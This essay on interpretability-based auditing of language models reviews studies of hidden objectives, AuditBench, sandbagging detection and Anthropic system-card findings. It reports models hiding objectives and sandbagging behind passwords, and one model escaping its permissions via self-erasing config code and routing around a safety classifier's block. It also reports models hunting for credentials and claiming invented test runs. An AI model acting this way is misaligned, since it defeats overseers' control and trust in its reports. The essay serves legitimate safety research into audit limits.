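Researchers can find out what an audit misses by testing it on models with a planted problem. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). One group trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Their methods included behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data.

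Three of the four teams found the objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without those samples failed. That team also had no access to the model's internals, so its failure doesn't show how much either kind of access contributed. The test included no harmless model, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

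A year later, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested audits on a much larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to resist confessing it. One version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another praises everything it sees from Anthropic researchers.

An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used a helper model to write many openings for the target model to continue as plain text. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had received the stronger training against confessing. The average success rate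 on these models across all tools was 22.2%.

We can use these figures to estimate how reassuring a failed search would be. In the table, we assume a 10% prior probability of a hidden behaviour and an audit that never raises a false alarm.

| Audit | Hidden behaviours found | Chance of a hidden behaviour if the audit finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Best tool | 58.0% | 4.5% |
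| Hardest models, average of all tools | 22.2% | 8.0% |
| Audit needed to reach a 1% chance | 90.9% | 1.0% |

A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, would probably do better. But counting ten guesses as one attempt is generous, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally. So we can't infer from these figures how well the best current audits would work on the best current models.

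Tools that read or change a model's internals helped only on some models. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training. Steering models towards honesty was especially unhelpful, because they often admitted to problems they didn't have and the agent pursued those false leads.

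A tool can also find the right evidence without leading the agent to the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming in this model, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. In another model, autoencoder features about AI governance helped the agent discover a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them. With each of three other tools, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 runs, so the internal evidence was useful but not essential.

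When the claim is that a model lacks a behaviour, methods that find different things can be more useful than methods that agree. The auditing agent found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs by conversation alone, but in only 37 when it also had summaries from an automated auditing program called Petri. The summaries helped it find deference to users who are wrong, raising its success from 17 runs to 41. An auditor who runs both versions separately would therefore cover more behaviours than one who repeats either version.

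Every model in *AuditBench* has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms either. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a test from the UK AI Security Institute and others, did include harmless models. One team trained five models. Two were sandbagging, which means they hid their abilities by doing worse on some capability tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

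A second team spent up to 160 person-hours looking for the sandbagging models by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using deception probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and labeling all three harmless ones as sandbagging. The probes responded to one sandbagging model on many tasks, but the odd habits also triggered them. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly.

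To win, the team had to assign at least a 90% probability to each real case of sandbagging and no more than 50% to any harmless model. Under the decision rule, a 90% threshold would suit a decision in which a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed case. Five models are too few to estimate error rates, but the result shows that even a claim that something is present needs testing on harmless models that look suspicious.

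The team had more success removing sandbagging than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It also improved some harmless models, which made it a poor detector but matters little when the goal is to remove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this training as a precaution, but note that models that hide their abilities strategically may be harder to correct than password-locked models.

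### How interpretability entered release assessments

In 2026, Anthropic used such evidence to assess models for which the correct answer was not known. Before making an early version of Claude Mythos Preview widely available to its own staff, the company ran about a dozen assessments in parallel over 24 hours. They included automated conversations, tests of whether the model was hiding its abilities, and a test in which researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognizing an evaluation. The reviewers found no evidence of consistent harmful goals and recommended internal use.

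Anthropic later reported that the review had missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only in monitored internal use. In one case, the model broke out of its permissions by injecting code into a configuration file, and designed the code to disable itself afterwards. The assessments shared a blind spot because none put enough pressure on the model in long sessions with real tools, and another dozen short tests would not have removed it. The worst behaviours were also rare, so even suitable tests would have needed many transcripts to catch them.

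Anthropic believes the final version is much better behaved. It decided against a general release because the model can find and exploit security flaws, not because of the interpretability results.

The same system card compares two ways of reading the model's activations to find out whether it privately suspected it was being tested. One was a linear probe, and the other was an activation verbalizer, which turns activations into short descriptions in plain English. Based on the verbalizer and the model's own words, 7.6% of its turns in automated audits showed signs of recognizing a test, and in most of those turns the model didn't mention it. The probe was noisy and its results correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's, but Anthropic was more confident about the transcripts that both methods flagged.

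That extra confidence is reasonable but limited, because both methods read activations from the same transcripts. A conversation that merely looks artificial could trigger both methods without affecting what the model does. As a control, Anthropic applied the verbalizer to about 2,700 turns from ordinary coding sessions and found signs of test recognition in only seven. The verbalizer therefore doesn't report recognition indiscriminately, but ordinary coding also looks much less like a test, so the control doesn't rule out that both methods were responding only to how artificial the conversations looked.

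An intervention on an earlier version of the model gave better evidence. When researchers suppressed directions linked to recognizing tests, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved somewhat more, mostly by cooperating with harmful requests. Suppressing random directions had smaller effects or no clear effect, so the representations seem to influence behaviour. The result also suggests that ordinary audits make the model look slightly better than it is.

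In another case, two methods seemed to disagree. A safety classifier blocked the model's attempt to write a script that would skip permission checks. The model then rewrote the script so that the user could add the forbidden setting later. During the rewrite, autoencoder features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, but the verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic combined the two readings, taking them to mean that the model represented that it was getting around a check, but not that doing so was wrong.

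That combination fits both results, but others might too. For example, the evasion and secrecy features may respond to text about permission checks whether or not the model represents the workaround as a violation. Researchers could test this by running the model on a similar script in which the user clearly has permission to skip the checks. If the features are just as active there, they aren't evidence that the model represents a violation.

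Choosing a fix requires even more care, because an accurate label for a feature doesn't tell a developer whether to strengthen it, weaken it or leave it alone. In one transcript, a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active while the model searched for login credentials that nobody had given it. Strengthening the feature reduced the searching because the model refused to continue more often. Weakening it also reduced the searching, because the model used ordinary methods instead. In other settings, moderately strengthening such features increased the bad behaviour.

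Later assessments used interpretability in similar ways. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded from such analyses that Claude Mythos 5 recognized some of its reckless actions as transgressive while it carried them out. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 described how an AI investigator looked for differences between what the model wrote and what it represented internally. The investigator used a natural language autoencoder, another tool that translates activations into words. Unlike the comparison in April, this analysis used only one method for reading activations.

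It did find specific problems. In one conversation, the model wrote that its new game strategy had won "in my runs", and the autoencoder's translation of its activations described these runs as invented. The transcript confirms that they were, since the model had no tool for running code, but the translation is the only evidence that the model knew it had invented them.

Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern. Readers can assess this judgement about the patterns from the examples. It would be weak evidence that the released model has no other problems, because the investigator studied transcripts that ordinary monitoring had already flagged, and the activations came from an early version. The same document puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low" instead of "very low", and attributes the change to incidents in which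 models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does make a claim of absence, arguing that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. The term roughly means dangerous tendencies that show up across many situations and that nobody has noticed. The report gives four reasons, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way these models were trained, and the alignment assessment. It says each reason alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger overall conclusion depends on the reasons being at least partly independent. They may not be, because earlier assessments could have missed the same problem as the current one, in which case past experience and the new assessment would both be wrong. The report also argues that safeguards would be somewhat likely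 to prevent catastrophe even if such misalignment existed, so it doesn't rely on absence alone.

### How complete an explanation has to be

Some researchers think that safety ultimately requires a full and correct account of a network. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues wrote that they wanted to be confident a model would never deliberately deceive people, and suggested that being able to list all of a network's features would be a big step towards showing that certain circuits don't exist. If researchers could check every part of a network and every interaction between parts, they wouldn't miss a mechanism because it was in a part nobody had studied. But no one can produce such a list for a large model, and even with one, people would still have to recognize harmful combinations of features that look harmless individually.

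In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and other researchers at Google DeepMind moved away from the goal of reverse-engineering networks almost completely. They choose problems that matter for safety, measure progress on tasks that stand in for those problems, and try simple methods before complicated ones. On this view, a partial explanation is good enough if it helps with the task.

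*AuditBench* supports the pragmatists' preference for simple methods, since prompting tools found more hidden behaviours than tools that use internals. In the sandbagging test, probes that had seemed useful gave false alarms when the models had unusual habits, which is a reason to be wary of stand-in tasks. The pragmatic approach therefore works best when researchers can check the result afterwards. Developers can do this when they fix a known problem, but they can't count the hidden problems that an audit of a real model missed.

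Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, care more about whether outsiders can check an explanation than about how complete it is. They are motivated partly by the dispute over group multiplication, a kind of ambiguity they consider unacceptable in fields like medicine. They propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms at any time, and gradually turn them into guidelines for auditors. The platform would also record which assumptions each claim depends on, and send a warning if an assumption turned out to be false.

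They illustrate an audit with an invented medical study. A model reads short descriptions of patients and labels possible heart attacks as urgent. Researchers use patching to identify the components responsible, and auditors check the data, the altered prompts and the baselines, then reproduce the main results. The auditors find no problems in these checks. But the researchers measured success by the probability of the label "urgent", and when the auditors instead use the difference between the logits for "urgent" and "non-urgent", several supposedly important components have no effect or the opposite effect.

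For example, suppose the model gives "urgent" and "non-urgent" a probability of 10% each and spreads the other 80% over unrelated words. If a patch lowers the total for the unrelated words to 40%, both labels can rise to 30%. The probability of "urgent" has tripled, but it still equals that of "non-urgent", so the logit difference is still zero. Two methods that both used the probability of "urgent" would agree on the wrong components.

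Lan and colleagues argue that practical success doesn't make such audits unnecessary, because people still need to define success and a benchmark may not represent the situations where a hospital will use the model. They also argue that standards wouldn't stifle research, because they propose minimal guidelines that researchers can revise. They admit that passing an audit doesn't prove a claim and that the platform has no active community yet.

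In the dispute over group multiplication, a guideline requiring suitable control networks would have exposed the weak evidence for the coset account, but it wouldn't have produced the joined account. The record of assumptions seems especially useful for safety decisions, because it would show when several supporting results depend on the same inputs or measure.

Williams and colleagues add that behavioural experiments also provide evidence about mechanisms. Unusual inputs and patterns of failure can show which algorithm a model uses, so an audit can study both behaviour and internals. This fits the audit results, where agents often used an internal clue to decide what to ask the model next.

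### What each decision requires

One method is enough to justify opening an investigation if it finds more in the model than in a suitable control, such as a random network or a harmless model. Researchers don't need a complete explanation or agreement between methods, because the investigation will test the claim. They should still track how often these findings turn out to be false alarms, since following up too many leaves reviewers less time for real problems.

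Evidence for choosing a fix should include an intervention on the model that will receive it. Two methods that only read activations can agree about what a feature represents without helping to predict what happens when someone changes it. Developers should test the fix on new inputs, compare it with a simpler one, and check whether another pathway restores the behaviour. They can accept weaker evidence if an unnecessary fix would do no harm, as with the training that restored the sandbagging models' performance.

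A robust result is strong enough to justify delaying a release if the methods' agreement rules out the most plausible innocent explanation, for example that the model is only processing text about deception. When the possible harm is very large compared with the downside of waiting, much weaker evidence is enough, and the developer shouldn't wait for researchers to agree on the exact mechanism. Two circuit analyses can both support the claim that a model computes a harmful plan, even if they locate that computation in different parts of the model.

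**Approving a release.** Agreement between methods that nothing is wrong is good evidence only under much stricter conditions. The methods must have found most planted problems in comparable models, including problems designed to be hard to find. They should also have different blind spots and be tested on the final version of the model in situations like those it will face in use, including long sessions with real tools. The *AuditBench* results fall well short of the 91% detection rate needed for a clean audit to reduce a 10% risk to 1%. Until audits reach that rate on comparable models, a developer who faces a potentially catastrophic loss should base approval mainly on evidence that the model can't cause the harm or that safeguards would stop it, and use interpretability to look for reasons not to release.
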